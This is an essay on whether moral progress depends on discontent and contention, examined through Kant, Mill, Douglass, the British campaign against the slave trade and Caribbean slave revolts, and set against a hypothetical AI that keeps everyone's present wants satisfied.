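# Discontent and dissent as causes of moral progress, and what would become of them if AI kept everyone satisfied

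## The claim that moral progress needs discontent

Moral progress is a lasting change in a society's beliefs, practices or institutions that makes them morally better. The standard examples are the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the end of legal racial segregation in the United States. Each of these changes had powerful opponents, and the people who spent decades campaigning for it were often a small minority. Some philosophers and activists have concluded from such cases that moral progress depends on people who are dissatisfied with things as they are.

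If they are right, there may be a problem with a want-satisfying AI, meaning a hypothetical system that has the power to keep everyone's present wants satisfied and does so by design. The argument runs in four steps:

1. Major moral improvements came about through contention, which is organised challenge to an accepted rule by petition, boycott, strike, protest, disobedience or revolt.
2. Contention came from people with unsatisfied wants.
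3. An AI that satisfied everyone's present wants would leave few such people.
4. So moral improvement would slow down or stop.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about history. Step 3 is a prediction, and step 4 follows only if nothing else could produce moral progress as contention did. In the extreme case, the result would be lock-in, where a society's values or institutions can no longer change, or can change only with great difficulty. The argument also assumes that people's morality will still have faults worth correcting when the system arrives, since otherwise nothing would be lost if progress stopped. This assumption seems fairly safe. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, points out that three hundred years ago very few people thought slavery wrong. It would be odd if ours were the first age not to overlook a wrong that serious.

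The main tests of step 1 are the British campaign against the slave trade, the revolts of enslaved people, the fight for votes for women and the American civil rights movement. Prohibition and eugenics complicate it, because dissatisfied and well-organised reformers won those fights too, and did harm. The treatment of animals tests step 2, because animals cannot campaign and the people who campaign for them are not the ones who suffer. Step 3 depends on whether comfort quiets dissent and on which wants such a system would satisfy. The evidence relevant to step 4 comes from models and experiments on how AI affects people's values, and from other ways morality might keep changing.

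### Which changes count as progress

Philosophers disagree about how much the word "progress" should cover. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden et al., 2021), a survey of the philosophical literature, distinguishes a broad conception, on which any morally desirable change counts, from narrow conceptions, on which only some do. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell count a change as progress only if people brought it about by exercising or improving their moral powers. On their view, a tyrant's death from cancer is good but is not moral progress.

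The choice between these conceptions affects the argument about AI. Suppose an AI system ended cruelty to children by rearranging everybody's circumstances, without changing anyone's mind about anything. This would be moral progress on the broad conception but not on Buchanan and Powell's. On theirs, the claim that a satisfied society makes no moral progress would be true partly by definition, so the broad conception allows a fairer test of it.

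Whether a world of satisfied wants counts as progress also depends on how progress is measured. If the measure is overall happiness, that world does very well from the start. Martha Nussbaum, another philosopher in the survey, proposes ten central capabilities that governments should secure for everyone. Her list includes practical reason and control over one's environment, so by her measure the same world might be getting worse.

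Testing the claim also raises a problem of circularity. To check whether contention produced moral progress, a historian needs a list of cases of progress, and the obvious way to make one is to pick changes that people now approve of, as many philosophers do. *Knowledge Versus Understanding*, a 2024 paper on what drives moral progress, treats the condemnation of slavery and women's right to vote as indisputable cases. According to Sauer and colleagues, critics object that this approach takes the status quo for granted and may reinforce Eurocentric ideas. The problem is worse for the claim about discontent, because the movements that won also shaped the standards by which later generations judge them. If other movements had won, the list would be different, and the people who inherited their standards might be just as sure of it.

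Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes looking at how a change came about before judging its outcome. She argues that if people reached the change by learning or discovery, that is a reason to think the outcome is progress. She names two such processes, the reduction of bias and experiments in living. In these experiments, people try out a new social arrangement and judge it by the experience of those who live under it.

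This is attractive, but it makes step 1 harder to defend. Anderson sees social movements as a way to correct the moral biases of the powerful. If a change counts as progress partly because a movement corrected those biases, then it is partly true by definition that progress came through movements. This problem seems to matter little for slavery, since hardly anyone needs a neutral proof that abolition was an improvement. It matters more for a reform like Prohibition, which its supporters also considered moral progress.

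### Who objects, and with what means

The American sociologist Howard Becker introduced the term moral entrepreneur for a person or group that campaigns for a new moral rule, whether good or bad. Moral entrepreneurs include William Lloyd Garrison, who applied the British case for immediate abolition to American slavery, and the campaigners who got alcohol banned in the United States. The term's neutrality is useful because campaigns for good and bad rules can use the same methods. Anderson credits British abolitionists with inventing the modern social movement, with its local chapters, petitions, slogans and publicity tours. When her interviewer remarked that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, had since adopted these methods, she agreed that social movements are not inherently progressive.

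Those abolitionist petitions are an example of contention on behalf of others. Self-advocacy is contention by the people whom the rule harms. In February 1851, a crowd of black Bostonians defied a law that threatened their own community by breaking into a court hearing and carrying off Shadrach, an escaped slave whom a deputy marshal had arrested. The success of either kind of campaign may depend on leverage, which is what a group can withhold or disrupt to force the powerful to respond. Striking workers have leverage because their employer needs their labour.

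Some people who have a grievance never raise it because their wants have shrunk to fit what their circumstances allow. Such wants are called adaptive preferences. A woman in a country that has never let women vote, for example, may sincerely say that she has no wish to. A system designed to satisfy present wants would leave her without a vote and still meet its goal. Wants about others, meaning preferences about how other people live or are treated, can have the opposite effect and keep a comfortable person discontented. An English Quaker with plenty to eat could still want the slaves of Jamaica freed, and more food would not satisfy that want.

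### Kant's shepherds

The oldest of three classic statements of the claim is in Immanuel Kant's 1784 essay *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*. Its fourth proposition is that nature develops human capacities through antagonism, by which Kant means what he calls unsocial sociability. People want company, but each also wants everything to go his own way. Each expects the others to resist him because he knows he would resist them, and this opposition rouses him from laziness. Vanity, greed and the love of power then drive him to seek a rank among people he can neither stand nor leave. People develop talents and then taste. As enlightenment continues, a rough natural feeling for right and wrong turns into definite principles, and a society held together by feeling becomes "a moral whole".

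Kant also describes how people would live without their unsociable traits. They would be like the shepherds of Arcadia, the idyllic countryside of pastoral poetry, living in "concord, contentment, and mutual affection". They would have nothing to complain of, but Kant thinks their reason and talents would remain undeveloped, and that people as good-natured as their sheep would have hardly more worth than their sheep. He gives their comfort little weight because, as he writes in the third proposition, nature seems to have aimed at human self-esteem more than at well-being.

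Kant's theory gives only limited support to the claim that moral progress needs discontent. The people he describes compete for rank and possessions. None of them objects to a rule because it is unjust, so the theory is closer to a theory of competition than of dissent. It also assumes that every natural capacity is destined to develop fully. A reader who doesn't believe nature has purposes needs another reason to think it bad that the shepherds' talents go unused.

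Kant wants law to limit conflict. In the fifth proposition, he compares citizens living under law to trees in a forest, which grow straight because each has to reach past its neighbours for the light. In the seventh, he looks ahead to a league of states that ends war. He admits a danger that "the vitality of mankind may fall asleep" under it, though he expects people's actions and counteractions to keep some balance. So Kant did not think peace alone would permanently end that vitality. Arcadia differs from the league because its shepherds have nothing left to contend over, in addition to being at peace.

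### Mill's good despot

John Stuart Mill's example in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) is closer to the case of AI, because his satisfied society has a manager. Mill was answering a common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He grants the despot good laws, fair courts, light taxes and honest officials. He notes that such a ruler would have to be all-seeing, but sets that difficulty aside for the sake of argument. The result would be a man of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people".

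Mill objects to the effect on the people. Few of them will take the trouble to think about public questions when their thinking can change nothing, so everyone except some scholars and officials loses any understanding of matters beyond private business. Their sympathies shrink too, because Mill thinks feeling depends on action, and a person with nothing to do for his country stops caring about it. Even religion narrows to a concern with one's own salvation. People attend to their material interests and, once the ruler has seen to those, to private amusements. Mill thinks a good despotism is worse for a civilised country than a bad one, because it saps people's energies more. He says Augustus's mild rule left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

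Later in the same chapter, Mill describes the kind of person this society lacks, writing that "improvement in human affairs is wholly the work of the uncontented characters". He contrasts an active type, which tries to change its circumstances, with a passive type, which gives in to them. He values discontent only when it is joined with energy. Most seeming contentment, he thinks, is really discontent combined with indolence, and it comes out as envy. He also admires people who are indifferent to their own comforts, provided that they have "a disinterested zeal to benefit others". This complicates the argument about AI, since a person with every private want satisfied could still be one of Mill's uncontented characters.

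It is also unclear whether satisfaction causes the harm Mill describes. The despot's subjects are comfortable, but they also have no say in how the country is run, and most of Mill's reasoning depends on the latter. He argues that their thinking declines because it has no practical use, and his remedy is participation, from jury service and parish office up to a share in sovereign power. A system that satisfied people's wants and left them to govern themselves might avoid much of his criticism.

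Mill considers a despot who holds back in this way and permits a free press and local self-government. He expects public opinion to turn against such a ruler sooner or later. The ruler must then either crush it or give way and become a constitutional king in all but name. Until then, the people are free only because he allows it. Mill thinks real education has a similar effect, because it makes people want control of their own affairs. As an example, he notes that the Jesuits had taught the leaders of the French Enlightenment. If he is right about education, a satisfied population might not stay satisfied, which counts against step 3.

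The chapter provides poor evidence. Mill says that nothing is more certain than his claim about uncontented characters, but he supports it with unreliable generalisations about striving Anglo-Saxons, patient Frenchmen and envious "Orientals". The argument about incentives to think does not depend on them.

The philosopher Lily Eva Frank (2019), in *What Do We Have to Lose?*, imagines a "moral Shangri-La" where drugs, nudges and devices make it easy to act rightly. One drug, Empathico, overcomes people's numbness to large numbers of victims. Frank rejects the worry that moral progress would stall there because people would grow complacent and stop questioning their customs. But she assumes that the technology promotes the right values, whereas a want-satisfying AI would serve whatever people wanted. Her thought experiment also removes a person's inner struggle against temptation or doubt,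 not the struggle between citizens and their rulers that Mill's despot ends.

### Douglass on struggle

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery in Maryland and become a leading abolitionist, gave the claim its most quotable form in *West India Emancipation*. He delivered the speech on 3 August 1857 in Canandaigua, New York, to mark the anniversary of the end of slavery in the British West Indies. The editors of his papers, who print it as *The Significance of Emancipation in the West Indies*, describe a largely black crowd of over a thousand. They say he was answering an objection from James McCune Smith, a black abolitionist he admired. Smith disliked such celebrations because Britain had compensated the slaveholders, and because he feared black Americans would come to expect freedom as a gift when they would have to win it.

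Douglass agreed that freedom has to be won, and argued that the enslaved West Indians had in fact fought for theirs. "If there is no struggle there is no progress," he said, adding that the struggle could be moral, physical or both, and that "power concedes nothing without a demand." He thought that a people will suffer as much injustice as it will quietly submit to, and will go on suffering it until it resists. On this view contentment is dangerous whatever its source, because the powerful take it as a sign that they need not stop.

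He also applied the point to his own side. He told the crowd that his enemies' abuse wore him down less than the "stolid contentment" of many black Americans, who he thought should have been "all on fire". He did not take their contentment as a sign that they were treated well, but a system that measured success by satisfaction would have had to.

Kant and Mill fear for the character of satisfied people, but Douglass is mostly talking about leverage. In his account of British emancipation, conscience and fear together moved the government, because William Wilberforce, the movement's leader in Parliament, showed that slavery was wrong and the revolts showed that it was dangerous. He even allows that the government's motive was mainly philanthropic, which concedes more than his slogans suggest. His maxim is also limited to the history of human liberty, in which somebody powerful has something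 to give up and somebody oppressed can demand it. When the victims can't make a demand, someone else has to make it for them.

Social movements may supply knowledge as well as pressure. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, calls progressive social movements "wellsprings of constructive moral inquiry", where people work out what justice requires. If she is right, a society without protest loses a source of information about what is wrong with it, which even a well-meaning ruler would need.

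### Rival explanations

Some moral improvements had no obvious campaign behind them. Violence and murder in Europe have fallen steeply since about 1450, and according to Sauer and colleagues, Buchanan and Powell attribute this largely to states getting better at keeping the peace. So step 1 cannot hold for every improvement, at least on the broad conception. Even where people did campaign for an improvement, something else may have caused it.

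One popular explanation of moral progress is that many people reason their way to better moral beliefs, and practice changes as a result. In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) examined both the general case that reasoning changes moral beliefs and attempts to explain particular episodes of moral progress this way. They found that the available evidence did not support the assumptions behind either.

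Another proposed cause of moral progress is a change in economic interests. On this theory, a rule falls once the people who profited from it no longer do. Douglass had met a version of this argument. He complained that Americans had searched for a discreditable motive behind British emancipation and, when they found none, loudly called it a failure.

The explanation from rising security is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that moral progress needs discontent. On this account, people extend their concern to strangers once they no longer fear for themselves. Buchanan and Powell hold a similar view, that human moral psychology allows the circle of concern to widen in certain favourable environments, such as those some modern societies provide. If security drives moral progress, an AI system that kept everyone fed, safe and satisfied should speed it up.

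## The campaign against the British slave trade

In 1713, the Treaty of Utrecht gave Britain the privilege of shipping slaves to Spain's American colonies, and Britons celebrated. Parliament outlawed the slave trade in 1807, after a campaign run mostly by people who had few grievances of their own. This makes the campaign a useful test of the claim that moral progress needs discontent.

### From the first petition to the Act

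Quakers made the first attempt in 1783, when they petitioned Parliament to legislate on the slave trade. MPs refused because they considered slavery too much a part of colonial life to change and the trade a necessary evil. In 1787, as the sociologist Kinga Makovi describes in *Structural Avenues for Mobilization* (2018), a mostly Quaker group founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in London. The Society corresponded with sympathisers in provincial towns and worked closely with Wilberforce, its ally in the House of Commons.

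Thomas Clarkson, one of the campaign's founders, gathered much of the evidence. He travelled to slaving ports such as Bristol and Liverpool to question sailors about what they had seen on board. The campaigners also distributed a diagram of a slave ship, the *Brookes*, with 454 people in its hold. Clarkson wrote that the diagram made an "instantaneous impression of horror upon all who saw it". In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown says the campaigners were making visible what everybody already knew and didn't want to think about.

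In 1788, Manchester sent Parliament a petition with about 11,000 signatures, a fifth of the city's population, and about a hundred other petitions arrived with it. In 1792, Manchester sent about 20,000 signatures and the rest of England about 380,000. People also boycotted slave-grown sugar, the most profitable plantation crop. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), the boycott brought together people of different classes and religions. Women could join it, whereas only five women are among the individual signatories of the one petition whose names survive.

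Parliament at first conceded only a limit on the number of slaves a ship could carry for its tonnage. In 1792, the Commons voted to end the trade gradually, by 1796, but the Lords insisted on hearing evidence first. Events abroad also hurt the campaign. News of the slave uprising in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) had arrived before the vote, and afterwards Britain went to war with France and the French Revolution turned into the Terror. The society's work stalled in about 1793 and did not resume until 1804.

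Britain banned the slave trade in stages. In 1805, a government order stopped the trade to colonies that Britain had conquered, except for imports of up to 3% of a colony's existing slave population. In 1806, the Commons voted to end the trade to foreign colonies and then to end the entire trade, and by 1807 the Lords had agreed to both.

The timing fits poorly with the idea that contention produced the Act. The huge petitions of 1788 and 1792 led to compromises, and there was no mass petitioning in 1806, when the Commons voted for abolition. Manchester's petition that year had 2,348 signatures, compared with 20,000 in 1792. For this reason, Makovi calls the link between petitioning and legislation dubious. The petitions may still have worked slowly, by making abolition a safe position for an MP to hold, but the dates alone can't establish this.

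### Anderson's theory of contention

British abolition is one of the central cases in Elizabeth Anderson's theory of what contention adds to argument. She explains the theory in a 2018 podcast episode from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*. She starts from the view that the rules of right and wrong are those that people can will together. Finding those rules requires learning what other people can accept, which nobody can do just by thinking.

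People are especially bad at learning what is right when those under their power have no way to make them answer for what they do. *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, by the philosopher Agnes Tam, summarises the theory that people who can enforce their demands find it very hard to tell what they want from what is right. When the two conflict, they distort the facts or the principle, often without noticing, until the obligation seems to go away.

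Anderson thinks argument alone rarely corrects this. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than Northern wage-earners, and many sincerely believed it. Appeals to the Golden Rule settled little, because the two sides disagreed about how it applied. A century later, she says, defenders of segregation were happy to talk indefinitely because the talks changed nothing.

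Contention does two things that argument doesn't: it disrupts the routines of the powerful, which makes complaints harder to ignore, and it gives the powerful information. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south to ask for enslavement. Anderson considers this powerful evidence about which group was better off. Contention can also show what the people making the complaints are capable of. Slaves who freed themselves or served in war made it harder to maintain that black people were unfit for freedom. Many white abolitionists saw slavery mainly as cruelty and offered pity and protection, but black abolitionists told them that the aim should be full political and legal rights.

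Anderson compares contention to a double-blind drug trial, which makes a conclusion more reliable but doesn't guarantee that it is true. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she adds that moral biases are more likely to be corrected when everyone affected can help design and interpret a social experiment.

Her example of a well-meaning person for whom argument was not enough is Nicolas de Condorcet, a philosopher of the French Enlightenment. Condorcet accepted that slavery violated the slaves' rights, but he proposed to end it so gradually that most people born into slavery in his day would have remained slaves for decades. According to Tam, he imagined that slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that the plantation economy would collapse. He also imagined that the masters, who he knew were guilty of rape and murder, could meanwhile teach their slaves to handle freedom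 responsibly. Yet he argued that women should have the vote and full equality immediately, and Anderson infers that he was biased.

The comparison is good evidence of bias, since Condorcet applied the same principle in two different ways. It is weaker evidence that power caused the bias, because as a man in eighteenth-century France he also had privileges over women, and he still demanded immediate equality for them. Anderson also points out that he was isolated from the slaves. He was not isolated from women, so isolation may explain more of the bias than privilege does.

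### Tam's objections

Tam agrees that British abolition was moral progress and that the movement was crucial to it, but she denies that the movement worked the way Anderson describes. On Anderson's theory, the oppressed must confront the powerful directly and on equal terms, but the people enslaved in the Caribbean could not do this in Britain. White Britons founded the society, signed most of the petitions and stopped buying sugar. Some former slaves, including Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, formed a group called the Sons of Africa and published books that refuted claims about black inferiority. But they were a small minority in the movement, and Cugoano called himself an African, not a Briton. Tam grants that slaves were also rebelling in the colonies, but because they had rebelled throughout history, she doubts that rebellion explains why the breakthrough came between 1787 and 1807.

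Tam also doubts that the British public had a moral error to correct. Speakers for the slave trade mostly avoided the question of justice and talked about Britain's economic interests, which suggests that they expected to lose the moral argument. Brown has similar evidence from the 1770s, when American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters. Neither side would have blamed the other if it saw nothing wrong with slavery. One of Anderson's examples is John Newton, a slave-ship captain. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he came to look back on his work with horror only after abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade. Tam replies that Newton may have changed his mind before the movement began and kept quiet until 1788, though she admits that historians dispute this.

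Some of Tam's own evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that the public already knew slavery was wrong. She quotes Robert Bisset, a Scottish writer of the time, who said that the whole nation had once agreed that Africans could be property, and that no opponent of arbitrary power had questioned whether this was just. Perhaps many people felt uneasy about slavery but few had thought it through.

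If Britons did know that slavery was wrong, something else must have kept them from acting, and Tam thinks it was a social norm. She follows the philosopher Margaret Gilbert in treating a norm as a joint commitment, which members of a group feel they owe to one another whatever its moral content. People wear black to a funeral, for example, because their community does. Tam argues that Britons felt bound in the same way to an idea of national honour built on property, free trade and prosperity, and that this outweighed their private scruples.

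On her account, the abolitionists won by changing what British honour required. The campaigner Granville Sharp called slavery a "national sin". Writers addressed their poems and pamphlets to "Britons", and abolitionists called the planters "colonials", as if they were foreigners. In the 1772 Somerset case, which Sharp had supported, Lord Mansfield ruled in favour of a fugitive slave, and the public took the ruling to mean that slavery was a colonial corruption of English law. According to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah similarly attributes the end of duelling, footbinding and the British slave trade to a change from old forms of honour to new ones.

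There is some evidence against the honour theory. The most common complaint in the petitions of 1788 was that the trade was "contrary to the principles of justice, humanity, good policy, and religion". That list omits national honour, but the towns copied their wording from one another, so it may be weak evidence of why any one person signed. Makovi also considers a related theory, that abolition restored national pride after Britain lost its American colonies, but she says this idea doesn't seem to appear in the campaign's propaganda, in parliamentary debates or even in the leaders' private letters. Patriotic appeals probably helped the campaign, but it is doubtful that they were the main reason people supported it.

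Tam concedes that both kinds of reasoning were necessary. She writes that Mansfield would not have ruled as he did without the slaves' resistance, and that there might have been no reason to reconsider British honour without the belief that slavery was inhumane. An appeal to a group's shared commitments also can't begin if every member is either unaware of the wrong or too timid to mention it.

Another weakness of Anderson's theory is that she generalises from few cases. Most of her evidence comes from slavery and the American civil rights movement. In both, contention preceded success, so they don't show how often contention fails. And if moral progress always required resistance by the victims, it would be hard to explain why there are laws against cruelty to small children, who have never organised.

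The history still supports a more modest claim, that private disapproval did not stop the trade for decades and that organised pressure put its abolition on Parliament's agenda. Anderson's theory also helps to explain what the campaign got wrong. According to Brown, none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted, and nearly all expected them to go on working once they were free. Most assumed that slavery would decline steadily once the trade stopped, but it did not. Cugoano, who had been a slave, was already arguing in 1787 for an end to slavery itself. Aiming only to end the trade may have been good tactics, but it left the people already enslaved in slavery. Contention on behalf of others was enough to end the trade, but the campaigners' distance from the victims seems to have affected what they thought to ask for.

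### Why the late 1780s

Brown's explanation begins with the gap between holding a moral view and acting on it. Unease about slavery was widespread by the 1780s and perhaps earlier, yet people who expressed horror at the trade usually did nothing. Brown thinks people rarely mobilise around their ethical beliefs, and that when they don't know how to stop an unpleasant practice, they more often find some justification for it.

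He thinks the American Revolution made action possible. Before it, a "conspiracy of silence" protected slavery, because everyone in the British Empire except the slaves benefited. When the political elite split over America, each side found it useful to blame the other for slavery, which made slavery a political issue. He doubts that Parliament could have taken up the subject without that split. American colonists had rebelled over a Tea Act that lowered their duties, so they would hardly have let London regulate their slaves.

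The Quakers were ready to take this opportunity. They had no fixed theology and tolerated dissent more than other churches did, so members who thought slaveholding was contrary to Quaker principles could win the argument within the Society of Friends. At first they wanted to keep their own community pure, but the politics of the revolutionary period led them to campaign publicly.

Brown doesn't think abolition was inevitable, and he believes slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century despite industrialisation. After 1815, Britain used diplomatic and military pressure to end the slave trades of other countries, including Portugal, France and the Netherlands. Brown says no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force. This is too strong, because the slaves of Saint-Domingue had freed themselves before Britain abolished either the slave trade or slavery.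 He also believes individuals mattered. He thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one.

Claims about what would have happened otherwise are hard to check, as Brown admits. This one matters because if economic growth would have ended slavery at about the same time anyway, the abolitionists' discontent made little difference, and a more contented Britain would have lost little. If Brown is right, a few unusually persistent people affected the lives of millions, and nothing guaranteed that anyone would have replaced them.

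### Economic explanations

The historian Eric Williams made the best-known argument for an economic cause of abolition in 1944. He argued that the British West Indies were in irreversible decline by the time of abolition, with inefficient slave labour, exhausted soil, and planters in debt or going bankrupt. In his view, Britain gave up something that was no longer profitable, and he claimed that the leaders of the movement directly profited from ending it. If he is right, step 1 of the argument about AI loses one of its main examples, because contention only sped up a change that was coming anyway.

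The historian Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 with *Econocide*, a book whose title suggests that Britain damaged its own economy. He and other historians collected figures on imports and exports, the state of the plantations, and the profits of both the plantations and the slave trade. According to Makovi, this work has refuted all of Williams's specific claims. Brown agrees that the movement arose when the slave trade was flourishing and at its height.

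Contemporaries didn't expect abolition to pay either. Manchester's factories used cotton from slave colonies, and some of their finished goods went to Africa in exchange for slaves. Critics accused the city's abolitionists of acting against their own interests and the nation's.

Later economic explanations are subtler. The historian David Brion Davis argued that antislavery helped the rising middle class by making free wage labour look respectable compared with slavery, though he did not think the abolitionists planned this. The historian Thomas Haskell argued that the growth of markets taught people to trace the distant consequences of their actions, so they began to feel responsible for suffering far away. Makovi objects that Haskell can't explain why no sustained movement against slavery arose among the Dutch or in the American South, though both were deeply involved in international markets.

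In *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (2023), the political scientists Figueroa and Fouka give economic interest a more defensible role. They compiled about 12,000 petitions against the slave trade and slavery from 1788 to 1833 and compared more than 9,000 parishes. To separate the effect of industry from other differences between places, they used coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills to predict where industry would grow. Parishes that industrialised sent more petitions. They propose that this was because industrialists had little income from slavery, held liberal values that set them apart from the old elites, and were becoming powerful enough to act on those values.

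Unlike Williams, Figueroa and Fouka argue that industrialists did not expect to gain from abolition and merely had little to lose. If manufacturers had wanted to break the planters' monopolies, one would expect MPs' views on free trade to have affected their votes on the 1833 Act that ended slavery in the colonies, but those views had no significant effect. Newspapers in industrial districts were also more likely to print humanitarian arguments against slavery. Economic change thus seems to have increased the number of people who could object to slavery without losing much, but it doesn't explain why they cared.

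### Who signed, and why

Makovi's data give the closest view of ordinary supporters. She studied the petition that residents of Manchester and Salford sent to the House of Lords in 1806, the only one whose signatures survive. People had to go to wherever the petition was on display to sign it, so adjacent names probably belong to people who came together. She compared the names with a trade directory of more than 10,000 residents to find occupations and addresses.

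Families often signed together. In 58 cases, people with the same surname signed one directly after another, whereas a random ordering would have produced about four. Only about a third of these families seem to have been Quakers, judging by surnames in Quaker burial records. People whose names were close together on the petition also tended to live or work close together, even among non-relatives and after allowing for occupation.

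The signatories clustered around certain inns, where newspapers circulated and travelling merchants stayed. Of the merchants who stayed there, 40% came from towns that had already petitioned against the trade, compared with the 22% or 23% she would have expected by chance. The merchants may have brought the ideas with them, though the statistical significance of this result depends on how she chose the inns and ran the comparison.

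Occupation made little difference to who signed. Manufacturers were about 48% of the directory and about 49% of the signatories whom Makovi could match to a single entry. Cotton and silk manufacturers, who might have feared for their business, signed about as often as their numbers would predict. Figueroa and Fouka stress that manufacturers were the largest group on this same petition, and add that they signed earlier than others. That manufacturers were the largest group is compatible with Makovi's finding, because they were also the largest group in the directory. Makovi's method is limited because she could find exact matches for only about half of the signatories, and the directory left out most of the poor.

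Makovi also compared 1,527 towns and villages in England and Wales. In 1788, a place was more likely to petition if it had a Quaker meeting, a resident Methodist preacher, more textile workers or a correspondent in touch with the London society. Exeter had such a correspondent, and Makovi estimates that its chance of petitioning was 85%, compared with 28% without one. By 1792, ties to London and Methodist preachers no longer had a statistically significant effect, but Quaker meetings and textile work still did. A place was also more likely to petition in 1792 if many towns 25 to 50 kilometres away had done so in 1788. The campaign was apparently now spreading from town to town without much direction from London.

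This suggests that a signature is weak evidence of deep personal discontent. Many people probably signed because a brother was signing, or because they had talked it over at an inn. The campaign needed a few people who would keep pressing the issue and many more who would agree when asked.

### Whose discontent it was

Most of the people in both groups opposed a wrong that was not done to them. A Manchester cotton manufacturer who signed in 1806 had no personal grievance against the slave trade, and might have expected to lose money by ending it. He still fits step 2 of the argument about AI, that contention comes from people with unsatisfied wants, but he wanted other people to change how they treated strangers across the Atlantic. Comfort didn't prevent him from wanting this, and it may have helped him act on it, if Figueroa and Fouka are right that rising incomes gave such people the power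 to do so.

The leaders also had private wants. Clarkson hoped to make his name through the cause, and the Quakers wanted to keep their own community distinct. Brown thinks that every abolitionist, except possibly the American Quaker Anthony Benezet, had another purpose that mattered at least as much to them, and he doesn't consider them insincere for it. A want-satisfying AI might have given Clarkson distinction more easily, but his horror at the *Brookes* would have remained unless the system also counted wants about other people.

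## Revolts by enslaved people and the end of slavery

Enslaved people had a far stronger grievance than the Manchester manufacturers who petitioned on their behalf, and they could act on it without winning anyone's sympathy, by burning crops, stopping work, running away or fighting. This self-advocacy gave them leverage because a plantation was worth little without its workers. In Saint-Domingue, Jamaica and the American South, large-scale resistance came shortly before emancipation, but historians disagree about how much it contributed to emancipation.

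### Saint-Domingue

About half a million slaves lived in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791, and the free population was already divided. Vincent Ogé, a free man of colour, had led a rising for the rights of people like himself. According to the University of Kentucky's *The Haitian Revolution (1791-1804)*, he did not try to win the slaves' support, and white troops soon crushed his movement.

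On the night of 22–23 August 1791, slaves in the north began a coordinated revolt, killing masters and burning plantations. The CARICOM Reparations Commission's *The End of the Plantocracy* puts the number of rebels at ten thousand at first and eighty thousand within three months. Sugar production almost stopped. By 1793, France was also at war with Britain and Spain and needed the rebels on its side, so its commissioner in the north declared the slaves there free. In February 1794, the revolutionary government in Paris abolished slavery in all French colonies.

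The revolt probably needed a receptive government to have this effect so quickly. Clegg's *Roads to Freedom* describes the historian Robin Blackburn's view that the turning point of the period was the Haitian Revolution together with its reception in Jacobin Paris. But Napoleon restored slavery in Guadeloupe in 1802, and it lasted there until 1848. He failed to restore it in Saint-Domingue because the former slaves had an army, which defeated the one he sent. On 1 January 1804, a group of generals declared the colony independent as Haiti. Several of them, including their leader Jean-Jacques Dessalines, had once been slaves, though Dubois notes in *Avengers of the New World* that some other signatories had owned slaves. Nobody kept a reliable count of the dead, but the usual estimates for the thirteen years run to six figures.

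### Jamaica and the Act of 1833

The Jamaican rising was much shorter, and it failed. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, led it. The historian Padraic Scanlan's *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* describes how tens of thousands of slaves put down their tools on Christmas Day 1831, and how fires broke out across the parish of Saint James two days later. British forces and the planters' militia had broken the main revolt by early January, although BlackPast's *The Baptist War (1831-1832)* describes two more months of guerrilla fighting in the mountains.

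Accounts of the deaths conflict, but by any of the counts below, nearly all the dead were black. The Gazette's *This month in history* reports that the fighting killed 14 planters and over 200 enslaved people, and that the authorities executed more than 300 people afterwards. BlackPast says the fourteen were free black supporters of the revolt, not planters. Understanding Slavery's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* says about 900 enslaved people died. A missionary quoted by Scanlan guessed that militiamen had murdered as many as 2,000 more.

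The colony hanged Sharpe on 23 May 1832. A week later, Parliament appointed a committee to consider how to abolish slavery, and in 1833 it passed the Emancipation Act, which took effect on 1 August 1834. Sharpe's execution can't have prompted the committee, because news took weeks to cross the Atlantic, but London had known about the rising for months. The Reform Act of June 1832 abolished many small boroughs where rich patrons had chosen the MP, and gave seats to towns such as Manchester that had petitioned against slavery for decades. The revolt and the reform came so close together that it is impossible to tell from the dates alone which mattered more for abolition.

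After the revolt was defeated, white colonists attacked Baptist and Methodist missionaries. Scanlan thinks this second wave of violence "forced Parliament's hand" by showing that the planters could not be trusted and that violence might break out on the island again. If so, the revolt had its effect partly by provoking slaveholders to discredit themselves in front of the people who governed them. The attacks on white preachers may have moved the British public more than the killing of hundreds of enslaved people, which would reflect badly on that public.

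Gott (2020), in *Slave Rebellions in the Caribbean Hasten the End of Slavery*, makes the stronger claim that the cumulative effect of an almost continuous series of revolts since 1791 obliged a reluctant government to give up slavery. He counts more than 20,000 rebels in the Jamaican rising, which he treats as the last in the series.

### Did revolts end slavery?

Marques, in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery*, argues that historians like Gott have greatly exaggerated the role of revolts in ending slavery. His essay opens Drescher and Emmer's *Who Abolished Slavery?*, which also includes ten replies by other historians. He argues mainly against the historian Nelly Schmidt, who wrote that a slave rebellion preceded and triggered every act of emancipation in the French, English, Spanish, Danish and Dutch colonies. The evidence for her view is mostly that revolts came before emancipation,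 along with two ways they could have helped cause it: successful revolts created areas of freedom, and unsuccessful ones frightened white people into giving way.

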